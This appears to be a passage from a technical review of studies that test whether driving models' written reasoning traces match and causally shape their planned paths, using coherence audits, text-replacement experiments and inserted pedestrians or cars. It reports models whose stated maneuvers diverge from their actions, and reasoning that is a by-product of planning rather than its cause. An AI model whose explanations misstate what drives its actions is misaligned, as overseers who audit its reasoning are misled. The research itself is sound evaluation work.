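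A path can carry out the stated maneuver even if it ends on the wrong side of the initial heading, because the road may bend. *Drive the Thoughts*, by Yu and colleagues, documents a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's trace described a nudge to the left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the initial heading. The road curved to the right, and the car did move left within its lane as stated, from 0.96 meters right of the center to 0.54 meters left of it.

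Manalu and colleagues do not compare the path with the lane, so bends could have hidden small nudges in their test too. This is an inference, but the distances make it plausible. Over the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo plan, a car at 50 km/h on a right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 meters moves about 4 meters to the right. If it also nudges one meter to the left, it still ends about 3 meters to the right.

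Bends in the road alone do not easily explain why the median endpoints were so close together. If left and right bends are equally common, they scatter the endpoints without shifting the medians. Nudges of one meter to each side should then leave the medians about 2 meters apart, although a sample of 155 outputs might by chance not show this gap. The medians might also be close because the car returns to the middle of its lane before the plan ends. The plan is long enough for the car to pass a parked truck and move back, in which case the endpoint would not show the nudge.

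AutoVLA's high agreement may partly reflect larger maneuvers. A gap of 7 meters suggests that many of its statements were about turns at intersections, which are too large for bends in the road to obscure. AutoVLA also received driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. The models do differ in these data, but this does not establish that the Alpamayo models steered the wrong way in half of the scenes.

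### Slowing down near an obstacle

Nguyen and colleagues compared stated and planned changes of speed in VLADriveBench's CARLA scenes. The labels from their audit gave the stated maneuver as accelerate, maintain speed or slow down. For the planned path, software compared the car's current speed with its controller's target speed. A difference of more than 10% counted as accelerating or slowing down, and a smaller one counted as maintaining speed, with the direction of the change as a second possible label. At walking pace and below, the threshold was a fixed 0.1 meters per second.

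The text could also have two labels. For example, "slow down" counted as a steady speed too if the car was already moving at 1 meter per second or less. An output passed if its text and path shared a label. The researchers averaged the results over each meter of road so that long waits would not dominate.

The table shows the percentage of agreement at more than 20 meters, 10 to 20 meters and less than 10 meters from the critical object. A dash means there were too few observations.

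| Critical object | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 91 / 74 / 76% | 80 / 92 / 59% | 91 / 100 / 95% |
| Red light | 87 / 83 / 77% | 72 / 84 / 87% | 73 / 67 / 96% |
| Green light | 90 / 84 / 88% | 76 / 86 / 62% | 80 / 55 / 50% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 98 / 100 / 98% | 96 / 50 / 74% | 99 / 82 / 52% |
| Stopped car in the car's lane | 100 / 92 / 90% | 87 / 64 / – | 96 / 13 / – |
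| Pedestrian crossing | 100 / 94 / 92% | 91 / 59 / 40% | 94 / 56 / 47% |
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 99 / 82 / 79% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 99 / 100% |

ORION's agreement never fell below 74%, while the Alpamayo models' agreement dropped sharply in several scenes as the car got closer to the object. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this drop to timing. The Alpamayo models brake early, so the car is moving very slowly well before it reaches the object, but they continue to write "slow down" while the planned path holds that low speed. This mismatch is mostly harmless because the car has already slowed.

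This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The rules already accept "slow down" with a steady speed when the car is almost stationary, so the remaining mismatches must occur at higher speeds. Between 2 and 4 meters per second, the Alpamayo paths received "maintain" as their main label in all but one of 4,542 observations, whether the stated maneuver was accelerating or slowing. ORION's path was labeled as accelerating in 95% of the cases where its stated maneuver was accelerating.

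The Alpamayo cars must have passed through this range of speeds whenever they slowed from normal speed to a crawl, yet the test recorded slowing as the main label only once. The 10% threshold may be too coarse. At 3 m/s, it requires a difference of 0.3 m/s, but if the controller's target is only a tenth of a second ahead, even braking at 1.5 m/s² changes the speed by just 0.15 m/s. ORION used a different controller, so the same threshold may have detected its speed changes more easily. Some of the gap between the models could therefore come from the measurement.

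A model's stated and planned maneuvers could also agree despite a serious error. When a pedestrian stood in ORION's lane 10 to 20 meters ahead, its text and path agreed 82% of the time, but only 25% of its reasoning traces mentioned the pedestrian. Even allowing for differences in how the researchers averaged these figures, many outputs must have omitted the pedestrian and still counted as coherent.

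### How many mismatches are dangerous

People can consider the lane, other traffic and the meaning of a sentence when they compare a trace with a path. Yu and colleagues had annotators make this comparison for the 100 Alpamayo 1.5 traces judged reliable in the *Drive the Thoughts* audit. The annotators saw the video, a top-down view of the path and the car's speeds. They called a pair inconsistent if the path contradicted the stated maneuver, left it out or clearly departed from it. They separately judged whether the path would create a hazard.

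| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path inconsistent with trace | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path consistent with trace | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Inconsistent paths were unsafe 27% of the time, compared with 3% for consistent ones. The seven paths that were both unsafe and inconsistent are clear reasoning-to-action errors, because the trace was sound and the path was worse. One of them turned left into the curb. Most of the other mismatches posed no danger, such as when the trace states a complete stop but the planned path only slows the car, still leaving enough room before the hazard.

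Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate rates precisely, especially in a sample chosen for variety. Yu and colleagues also searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 unsafe paths with reliable traces, of which 10 were inconsistent with the trace and 5 consistent. A path can therefore follow a sensible maneuver and still be dangerous, for example by changing lanes as announced but cutting too close to another car.

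The same annotations show that simple rules can be unreliable. Yu and colleagues built a checker that matched phrases in the trace with labels for the path, following the method described in *Alpamayo-R1*. It flagged 22 of the 100 pairs as inconsistent, but the annotators agreed with only 9 of these, and it missed 17 of the 26 inconsistent pairs. Judging the path relative to the lane removed false alarms on 21 different pairs across four model judges. In 16 of these pairs, the sideways movement measured from the lane differed by at least a meter from that measured from the initial heading. This supports the concern about bends in the other tests. The much lower mismatch rate that people found for Alpamayo 1.5 also supports it, but this 26% is not directly comparable with the 84% from KITScenes LongTail because the scenes differ and Yu and colleagues excluded unreliable traces.

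Thresholds for counting a maneuver as completed can cause similar problems. The keyword audit counted 37.9% of Alpamayo R1's announced stops as not completed, probably in some cases because of the threshold. *Commit2Drive* (2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by defining the decision in terms of the path. The model states a type of maneuver and a number, and one fixed rule can derive both from any trajectory. This gives agreement between the text and the path an exact meaning, but it does not show why they agree.

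### Agreement without influence

Text and path can agree without either affecting the other, because both depend on the same images. Suppose a model chooses its text and its path separately, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in at least 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9).

OneVL had the highest coherence of the four driving models in KITScenes LongTail, although its path does not depend on its written explanation. ORION's text does enter its planner, but when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text, the path did not change according to the new text's meaning. They conclude that the agreement between ORION's text and path is high because each responds separately to the same scene.

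Foutter and colleagues make the argument formally. They define a strict form of faithfulness in which information about the scene can reach the path only through the written reasoning. They then list five pairs that should be consistent in such a model:

- the scene and its description
- the description and the justification for the maneuver
- the justification and the maneuver
- the maneuver and the path
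- the justification and the path

Let R(u, v) be 1 if the pair u and v is consistent and 0 if it is not. The consistency of the whole output is the product over the five pairs:

F = Π R(u, v)

A single inconsistent pair makes F equal to 0. If the model is faithful in this strict sense and the judge of consistency never errs, F is always 1. But F can also be 1 for an unfaithful model, because a model can plan directly from the images and still write an explanation that matches the plan.

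In the Alpamayo models, the text can influence the path without fully determining it. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text less often than ORION's did in many of the CARLA scenes, but it still responded to the meaning of replacement text.

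## Experiments that rewrite the reasoning and measure the path

A model's reasoning text and path can agree without one influencing the other. To test for influence, researchers replace the reasoning text, keep the images and all other inputs fixed, and generate the path again. The results vary between models. ORION's path changes when its text changes, but the changes don't reflect what the text means. For Alpamayo 1.5, different groups have reported a strong influence, a weak one and none.

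### Replacing the text and nothing else

The experiment compares a path drawn from p(a | c, x) with one drawn from p(a | c′, x), where x is the input, c is the trace, and c′ is the replacement text.

For the Alpamayo models, Nguyen and colleagues swap the tokens of the trace and run the language model over the new ones in order. The action decoder then receives the stored states it would have received if the model had written the new sentence, while the states for the images stay the same. The decoder starts from random noise, so they use the same noise for both paths. For ORION, they replace the answers from all three question rounds before the model compresses them into its planning token.

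The method does not work for every model. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its planner does not receive the reasoning, and ImpromptuVLA because it outputs a fixed template with no specific decision to edit.

One control is to put the model's own text back through the same procedure. If the path changes, the procedure itself is disturbing the model. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, both Alpamayo models produced exactly the same path. ORION's path differed by less than 2 millimeters after three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor.

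A second control deals with wording. A path may shift when the words change even if their meaning does not. Manalu and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = d_edit − d_paraphrase

Here d_edit is the ADE between the paths generated from the edited and original texts, and d_paraphrase is the same distance for the paraphrase.

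Suppose the original trace is "Slow down and move left because cones close the right lane ahead," and each path has four points. A paraphrase moves the points by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 meters, so d_paraphrase is 0.3 meters. Changing "left" to "right" moves them by 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.7 meters, so d_edit is 0.9 meters. The effect of the changed meaning is Δ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 meters.

To judge whether 0.6 meters is a lot, Manalu and colleagues compare it with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. If that shift is 3 meters, the changed meaning has 20% of the effect of removing the images. Δ measures how much farther the path moved, but not in which direction. In the example, the path could have moved to the right, consistent with the edited text, or become longer.

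### Text that matters without its meaning

Nguyen and colleagues ran ORION on an empty city street in CARLA and inserted different texts. The table shows how each text changed the car's planned travel distance over three seconds, averaged across nine random seeds.

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian blocking the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
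| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 m |
| One of ORION's own texts that made it slow down | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

The texts about a pedestrian and a red light lengthened the planned path. ORION's own text shortened it, even though it describes a clear road and calls for maintaining speed. Shuffling the words destroyed the meaning but barely changed the effect, and repeating a single word roughly doubled the effect.

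The same pattern appeared when ORION drove with the inserted text. Its average speed was 6.45 meters per second with its own reasoning, 8.17 with the pedestrian text and 3.53 with 150 repetitions of "depicts" in each answer. The planning token apparently gives the planner some information about the text's length and vocabulary, but little about its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as a learned pattern that looks arbitrary without access to the training data.

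Manalu and colleagues tested four models on real footage, using 799 nuScenes scenes and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV. They made five kinds of edits:

- **Deleted:** The reasoning is empty.
- **Filler:** Meaningless characters take up the same number of tokens.
- **Rewritten:** A language model changes the decision, for example from a nudge to the left to a nudge to the right.
- **Negated:** A fixed template cancels the decision, for example by stating that there is no need to stop.
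- **Swapped:** The decision comes from another scene with a different maneuver.

The next table gives Δ for each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the paper's average displacements.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
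| ORION, nuScenes | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |

Removing the reasoning text or replacing it with filler changed AutoVLA's and ORION's paths the most. Rewriting the decision moved ORION's path slightly less than paraphrasing did, so its value is negative. AutoVLA's result is more surprising because the model generates its path directly after its reasoning, in the same sequence. This direct connection evidently does not ensure that the model uses the meaning of the reasoning.

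An empty or meaningless reasoning trace may be unlike anything in these models' training, and unfamiliar input can disturb a network regardless of what the missing text would have contained. The large effects of deleting the reasoning therefore do not show that the models need it to plan.

The edits to ORION and AutoVLA were also narrower than those to the Alpamayo models. In ORION, Manalu and colleagues changed the justification but kept the recommended action before it, and in AutoVLA they changed only the block that explains the action. In the Alpamayo models, they changed the whole sentence. Some of the contrast between the models could therefore come from how much of the original decision remained after the edit. The CARLA experiment addresses this concern for ORION, because replacing all three answers still produced no sensible response to their meaning.

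### Text whose meaning moves the path

Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to all three edits that changed the decision and hardly at all to the two that removed the meaning. Rewriting the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 meters more than a paraphrase did, and its endpoint 2.1 meters more.

In the CARLA experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed in the direction that each inserted sentence called for. On the empty city street, a sentence that called for stopping because a pedestrian was blocking the lane shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 meters. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 meters, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 meters. On a suburban street, the corresponding changes were −0.33, −0.33 and +0.23 meters. ORION's plans became longer whether the text called for stopping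 or accelerating.

The effects on a single plan were small. The sentence called for a stop, but the model planned to go only slightly slower. Constant extra braking b shortens the distance covered in t seconds by ½bt², so a 0.39-meter reduction over two seconds corresponds to about 0.2 meters per second squared, compared with around 1.5 for gentle braking.

The effect grew when the sentence was inserted at every step of a drive. With the sentence about the stationary car, the driven car was 2.1 meters behind its normal progress after two seconds and 20.1 meters behind after 5.9 seconds, about a third of the route (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 meters). Each plan slowed the car a little, and the next plan started from the lower speed. Ego history probably amplified the effect, since a model that tends to continue its recent motion will also continue a slowdown. The sentence about accelerating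 had no measurable effect on the distance driven.

Alpamayo R1 responded less consistently. In CARLA, the two sentences about stopping shortened its plans by only 0.04 and 0.07 meters. On real footage, it responded to rewritten decisions but barely to negated or swapped ones, although all three edits change the maneuver. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stronger response of version 1.5 to reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in other ways.

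### Missing and meaningless text

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path barely more than paraphrasing it did, but contradicting the reasoning moved the path considerably. The model's own trace mostly repeats what the decoder can already get from the images, so deleting it removes little information (the mutual information I(a; c | x), defined earlier, is small). A false trace adds content that the images do not contain, and the decoder partly follows it. Wrong reasoning can therefore make a model plan badly even if it plans equally well with its reasoning removed.

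This distinction matters for the tests by Wagner and colleagues on KITScenes LongTail. They hid the trace from the decoder in Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating their reasoning, in OneVL's case by removing the hidden reasoning tokens. No model's planning score changed by more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Three of the four scores rose slightly, including Alpamayo 1.5's, from 4.69 to 4.81.

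Wagner and colleagues also made the reasoning of the two Alpamayo models nonsensical by raising the sampling temperature T. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and picks it with a probability proportional to

exp(zᵢ / T)

A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more equal, so unlikely words appear more often until the sentences become incoherent. The researchers excluded AutoVLA because it uses a single temperature for its text and its path, so a worse path could have come from randomness in sampling the path rather than from the incoherent text.

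As the temperature rose, coherence between text and path dropped sharply, while planning scores fell only moderately. The drop in coherence was inevitable, because a nonsensical trace states no maneuver for the path to match. The moderate fall in planning scores is more informative because it suggests that the decoders can largely ignore nonsense, which fits the weak effect of filler on Alpamayo 1.5. It does not show how the decoders would respond to a fluent but false sentence.

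The planning score also measures influence only indirectly, because it rates how good a path is, not how much it changed. Two different paths can get the same score. When the researchers hid Alpamayo 1.5's trace, the average distance between the model's path and the expert's fell from 3.30 to 2.95 meters. By the triangle inequality, the model's paths must have moved by at least 0.35 meters on average. However, results varied by up to 0.26 meters between runs, so part of the change may be random.

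### Traces from other scenes

Replacement text can also come from the model itself. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, swapped Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces among 120 real US clips with moderate speeds and curved roads. In separate runs, they blanked the cameras, removed the ego history, or removed only the turning information in that history. Each time, they averaged six sampled paths and measured how far the average shifted forward or backward and to the side.

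Swapping the traces caused the smallest forward or backward shift of the four changes. Removing the ego history caused the largest by far, roughly ten times the shift from blanking the cameras. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning has little effect on the planned speed.

However, many swaps may not have changed the stated maneuver. In ordinary driving, traces from different clips often give the same maneuver, such as keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Manalu and colleagues picked replacement sentences with a different maneuver, but Cercola and colleagues do not describe doing so. If only one swap in four changed the maneuver, the average effect would be about a quarter of the effect of a deliberate contradiction. ReactBench-AD, a benchmark of edited driving scenes, instead swaps the traces of an edited scene and its original.

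A second test by Cercola and colleagues produced a much larger change in the text. In CARLA, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance barely changed, growing by 0.41 meters. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the researchers treat this test only as supporting evidence. They also found that most plans with an obstacle 8 meters away already braked nearly to a stop, so there may have been little distance left to cut.

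Chembu and colleagues used five contradictory traces in one nuScenes scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The traces described an approaching pedestrian, a red light that required emergency braking, a reason to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. The researchers tried each trace with and without the camera images and the ego history.

Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path whichever reasoning trace it was given, even without images or ego history. OpenREAD's path also did not depend on the trace when the model had images. Without images, its path varied with the trace, and it varied more when the ego history was missing too. OpenREAD had therefore learned a link between text and path, but the images overrode it.

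The researchers judged these results from plots of the paths, where a shift of the size measured in CARLA would be hard to see. At 10 meters per second, the car covers 20 meters in two seconds, so a 0.39-meter shift is about 2% of the path. The complete lack of response without images or ego history is harder to explain, because text was then the main information left. Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond under any of the conditions, so the test provides no evidence that the replacement text reached its decoder.

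### Changes described in the prompt

Chembu and colleagues also tested whether models could plan for an imagined change. They left the images as they were and described the change in the prompt, such as a person stepping onto a crosswalk as the car approached. Language models and planning software produced 1,000 reference paths, and the researchers removed any that led to a collision or left the road. In 209 cases, the model had to plan the next three seconds. In the other 791, it had to work out how the car would have moved over the previous two seconds, which differs from normal planning.

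Most models adapted poorly. ORION gave practically the same path as for the real scene in 98.7% of cases, and SimLingo in 80.4%. Alpamayo 1.5 kept its path in 34.0% of cases and made a meaningful change in the right direction in only 16.8%. WiseAD did best, making such a change in 48.7% of cases, although its ordinary paths were less accurate than Alpamayo 1.5's.

The paper sorts the failures into three patterns: paths that stay frozen, paths that swerve too far, and short paths that brake or continue straight by default. It relies partly on the ratio of a model's error in the imagined scene to its error in the real one, and treats a high ratio as a sign of swerving. But a frozen path can also produce a high ratio. If an imagined pedestrian requires a stop and the model keeps its accurate path for the real scene, its error rises sharply because the correct path has changed. RecogDrive's error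 rose by a factor of 3.6 for questions about the next three seconds, yet its path stayed practically the same in 89.0% of all cases.

The comparison with text replacement is also limited because the change appears in the question rather than in the model's own reasoning. The change conflicts with the images too, so it may be sensible for a model to rely on the images when the text describes a pedestrian who isn't there. The example prompt for Alpamayo 1.5 also specifies text output for the future positions, so the paths may not have come from the decoder that would steer a car.

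### Is reasoning a by-product of training?

Before these experiments, researchers studied the link between reasoning and planning by training different models and comparing them. For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built about 50,000 driving examples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. They used GPT-4.1 to write the reasoning for each example and gave it the driver's future path beforehand. The researchers then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the data with different parts removed.

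The motion and route data in the table are the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal, all given as text. The scores are for three seconds of simulated driving in which other traffic does not react.

| Training data and input | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route data | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.5 |
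| Images and reasoning only | 79.2 |

A model without reasoning scored as well as one with it, and so did a model that had never received an image. Removing the motion and route data lowered the score by 13 points. The complete model scored 91.7 after reinforcement learning was added, which was no improvement. The rewards covered path accuracy and answer format, but not whether the path followed the reasoning.

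Song and colleagues also measured how the model trained with reinforcement learning divided its attention among its inputs as it generated the path. In the last layer, 27.0% went to the motion and route data, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. They interpret this as further evidence that planning bypasses the reasoning. But 19.4% is a substantial share, and in the middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the motion and route data. Attention also does not measure how much an input changes the path.

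Another test mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so that a car that had come from the left appeared to have come from the right. The planned path also switched direction, following the false history, while the reasoning often still supported the original direction, which was correct for the images. This is stronger evidence than the attention figures because it comes from changing an input to a trained model and observing the result.

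Based on these findings, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. It holds that training teaches models to plan from shortcuts in the motion and route data, and that the reasoning is a by-product rather than a cause of the path.

Manalu and colleagues object that the training comparisons do not edit the reasoning of a fixed model. The comparisons show whether learning to write reasoning improves planning, but not whether a given model's path depends on what it has written. Two models can reach the same score even if one follows its text closely and the other, trained without text, has learned to plan directly from the car's motion.

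The test was also a poor way to detect a benefit from reasoning. If a model without images scores 92.5, the first three seconds of most drives must depend largely on the car's current motion. A description of the road can improve such plans very little, even if the model uses it.

The later text edits support part of the hypothesis. ORION's path does not depend on the meaning of its reasoning, and AutoVLA's depends on it only weakly. But changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changes its path, so reasoning is not always a by-product.

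### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal. Manalu and colleagues find it sensitive to meaning but describe the overall link between reasoning and action as weak. Wagner and colleagues also describe the link as weak. Cercola and colleagues find that the reasoning has little influence on speed, and Chembu and colleagues call it ornamental. Four differences between the studies could explain this disagreement.

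Unfamiliar images may have strengthened the effect in CARLA by making Alpamayo 1.5's decoder rely less on the images and more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. By a rough calculation, extra braking b throughout a plan of T seconds produces an ADE of about bT²/6. With b at 0.2 meters per second squared and T at 6.4 seconds, this is about 1.4 meters, roughly twice the 0.64 meters that Manalu and colleagues measured for rewritten decisions on real footage. The gap is consistent with unfamiliar images strengthening the effect, but the texts also differed, since many edits on real footage changed a small nudge rather than calling for a stop. The effect also appeared on real footage, so the simulated images cannot fully explain it.

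The difference between speed and steering at most partly explains the conflicting results. The CARLA experiment measured only forward distance, while the mismatch between Alpamayo 1.5's stated directions and the endpoints of its paths concerned steering. The model might therefore follow its text when choosing a speed but not when choosing a side. However, the swap test by Cercola and colleagues found little effect on speed, so the studies disagree about speed as well. Manalu and colleagues changed decisions about both speed and direction but did not report the effects separately. Their ADE probably reflects speed more than steering, because over 6.4 seconds a small change in speed produces a larger displacement than most small sideways shifts.

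Much of the disagreement comes from what the effects are compared with. Nguyen and colleagues based their verdict partly on Cohen's d, which divides the average effect by its standard deviation. The sentence about the stationary car shortened the plans by an average of only 0.39 meters, but it did so fairly consistently, which gave a d of −1.04, conventionally a large effect. The strongest edit on real footage had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. In a set of unusual scenes, Cercola and colleagues found that removing the ego history moved the forward plan about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. If that ratio held for the other study's measure, the strongest edit would have less than 2% of the effect of removing the history.

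None of these comparisons measures danger directly. When the same text stayed in place, its small effect on each plan added up, leaving the car 20 meters behind in under six seconds. False text also led to crashes in scenes with real obstacles. In normal driving the trace can change with every plan, so a single false sentence would probably have much less effect than one repeated throughout the drive.

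The samples also differ in size and variety. Nguyen and colleagues collected hundreds of plans from only two empty streets, so their extremely small p-values show that the effect was repeatable on those streets but not that it would be equally large elsewhere. Chembu and colleagues have one scene and no measured distances, so their finding of no effect is weak evidence against results from 349 real events with three random seeds each. The 120 clips with swapped traces are a more serious challenge. Repeating that test only with traces that call for a different speed would show whether the weak effect came from the model or from swaps that barely changed the instruction.

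## Experiments that add or remove objects in the scene

Replacing a model's text while keeping its images fixed tests whether the path depends on the text. Researchers test whether both the text and the path depend on the scene by adding an object to the camera images or removing one, while keeping every other input the same. The model then writes new text and plans a new path. The original and edited images form a counterfactual pair.

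Pairs of original and edited images help separate two failures that lead to the same crash. A model that plans to drive through a pedestrian may have failed to detect them, or detected them and not acted. If the model's text mentions the pedestrian only for the edited images, the model must have detected them. If the planned path still barely changes, the failure came after detection. If neither the text nor the path changes, researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it detected the pedestrian.

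Ordinary recordings are less useful for this purpose. When a person blocks the lane, the human driver has usually started to brake, and the ego history contains that braking, so a model could plan a stop just by continuing the slowdown. In a counterfactual pair, the ego history is the same for both images, so it cannot explain a difference between the two paths.

### Placing a pedestrian on the car's path

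Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted computer-generated people and cars into 3,228 NAVSIM scenes and 1,045 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The car was moving at 5 to 40 km/h in all of them. Each scene has versions with a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car, which the software creates in four steps:

1. It finds the point that the front bumper reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the real drive. This interval is the look-ahead time τ.
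2. It places the standing pedestrian or the car at that point. The crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 meters per second and gets there after τ seconds.
3. It renders one of 42 human figures or seven cars with a 3D graphics program, matching the light in the scene and adding a shadow.
4. It pastes the object into four recent frames from up to four cameras and hides any part that a closer object should cover.

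Only the pixels of the object and its shadow change. A car at a steady speed v is a distance vτ from the object, so stopping in time takes a deceleration of

b = v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ)

At 40 km/h and τ = 2 seconds, the required deceleration is 2.8 meters per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. At τ = 0.5 seconds, any speed above 29 km/h would require more than 8 meters per second squared, about the limit of a passenger car on a dry road.

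A plan is safe if it causes no collision in its first four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the drivable area. Let P be the share of safe plans, y_O the plans for the original images, y_E the plans for the edited images, and S_E the edited scenes. The safety change is

ΔP = P(y_E; S_E) − P(y_O; S_E)

Both sets of plans are scored against the inserted object, although the model made the original plans without seeing it. The second term is therefore the share of plans that would have been safe without any reaction, for example because the model planned to turn earlier than the human driver did. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead in the PhysicalAI-AV scenes, 38.0% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans for the edited images were safe, compared with 2.3% of its original plans, so ΔP is 35.7 percentage points.

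### Results for six models

That was the best result in the test, but 62.0% of the plans were still unsafe. The table shows ΔP in percentage points for τ = 2 seconds, the longest look-ahead time. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which use video generators instead of VLMs as their base.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
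| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, PhysicalAI-AV | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| RecogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

At τ = 0.5 seconds, no model gained as much as one point. Some of those collisions were unavoidable, but excluding them changed ΔP by at most 0.2 points.

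The Alpamayo models reacted, but usually not enough. In the PhysicalAI-AV scenes with a standing pedestrian 1.5 seconds ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's average speed at contact fell from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h, counting only scenes in which both plans ended in a collision. The other four models never reduced this speed by as much as 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of AutoVLA's paths moved by less than 5 centimeters on average.

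The Alpamayo results on NAVSIM call for some caution because these scenes have fewer camera views than the models were designed for, and the frames are further apart in time. With a stationary car added two seconds ahead, 59% of Alpamayo 2's plans avoided the car, but only 33% were safe overall, because the other plans that avoided it hit something else or left the drivable area. Its plans for the original images, without the added car, would also have missed the car 36% of the time. Its paths evidently often strayed from the human driver's route on this unfamiliar input, so its avoidance rate needs to be compared with that of the original plans.

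### Could the pasted objects be to blame?

The inserted objects are not fully photorealistic, so a model might not recognize them or might treat them as image errors. Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on the edited front-camera images, and it found the inserted object in 99.3% of them, so the objects were at least recognizable.

The second check used 308 real scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 meters ahead. The researchers changed only the motion data, so that the car appeared to be approaching the vehicle at a steady speed. They tested only RecogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which use a single frame, so no earlier images contradict the false speed. At τ = 1.5 seconds, at most 1.0% of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 meters per second squared would always have been enough. At τ = 2 seconds, between 23% and 29% were safe. Pasted graphics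 therefore cannot be the main reason these three models fail. The check does not cover the Alpamayo models.

The scenes are also unusual because the ego history shows steady driving toward an obstacle. A human driver would rarely be traveling at full speed two seconds from a person standing in plain view, so this combination is probably scarce in training data. Because the benchmark tests a late emergency, a model that fails it might still slow down for a pedestrian 60 meters away.

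### What the text called for

Only the two Alpamayo models consistently wrote reasoning about the scene. AutoVLA can do so, but in this test it always switched to its fast mode and produced the same generic text.

When the researchers inserted a pedestrian into the PhysicalAI-AV scenes, Alpamayo's text changed in the vast majority of cases to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing, yielding or stopping, but most of the paths still led to a collision. Many of these outputs are reasoning-to-action errors, because the model identified the hazard in its text but produced a path that did not avoid it. The exact share is unclear because a path that slows a little follows the instruction "slow down" even if it ends in a collision.

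When a stationary car was inserted into the scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2's in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it would keep its distance from the vehicle, which is normal behind moving traffic. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect a bias from training, in which vehicles ahead are usually moving.

Better recognition in the text did not reliably go with safer paths. Alpamayo 1.5 described the standing pedestrian as standing in the lane 60% of the time, and Alpamayo 2 did so 56% of the time. But by the last half second of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was 13.0 km/h slower than in its original plan, while Alpamayo 2 was 7.7 km/h slower. Alpamayo 2's safety also improved more with stationary cars than with standing pedestrians, although it described the cars as stationary less than half as often as it described the pedestrians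 as standing.

### Swapping the text between the two scenes

To separate the effect of the images from that of the text, the researchers combined each set of images with the text from the other half of the pair. They scored all four combinations against the inserted object at τ = 2 seconds.

Most of the safety gain came from the images. Showing the pedestrian in the images helped much more than supplying text that called for the car to yield when the pedestrian was not shown. The text still affected the path, since when the pedestrian was visible, text written for the edited scene led to safer paths than text written for the empty road.

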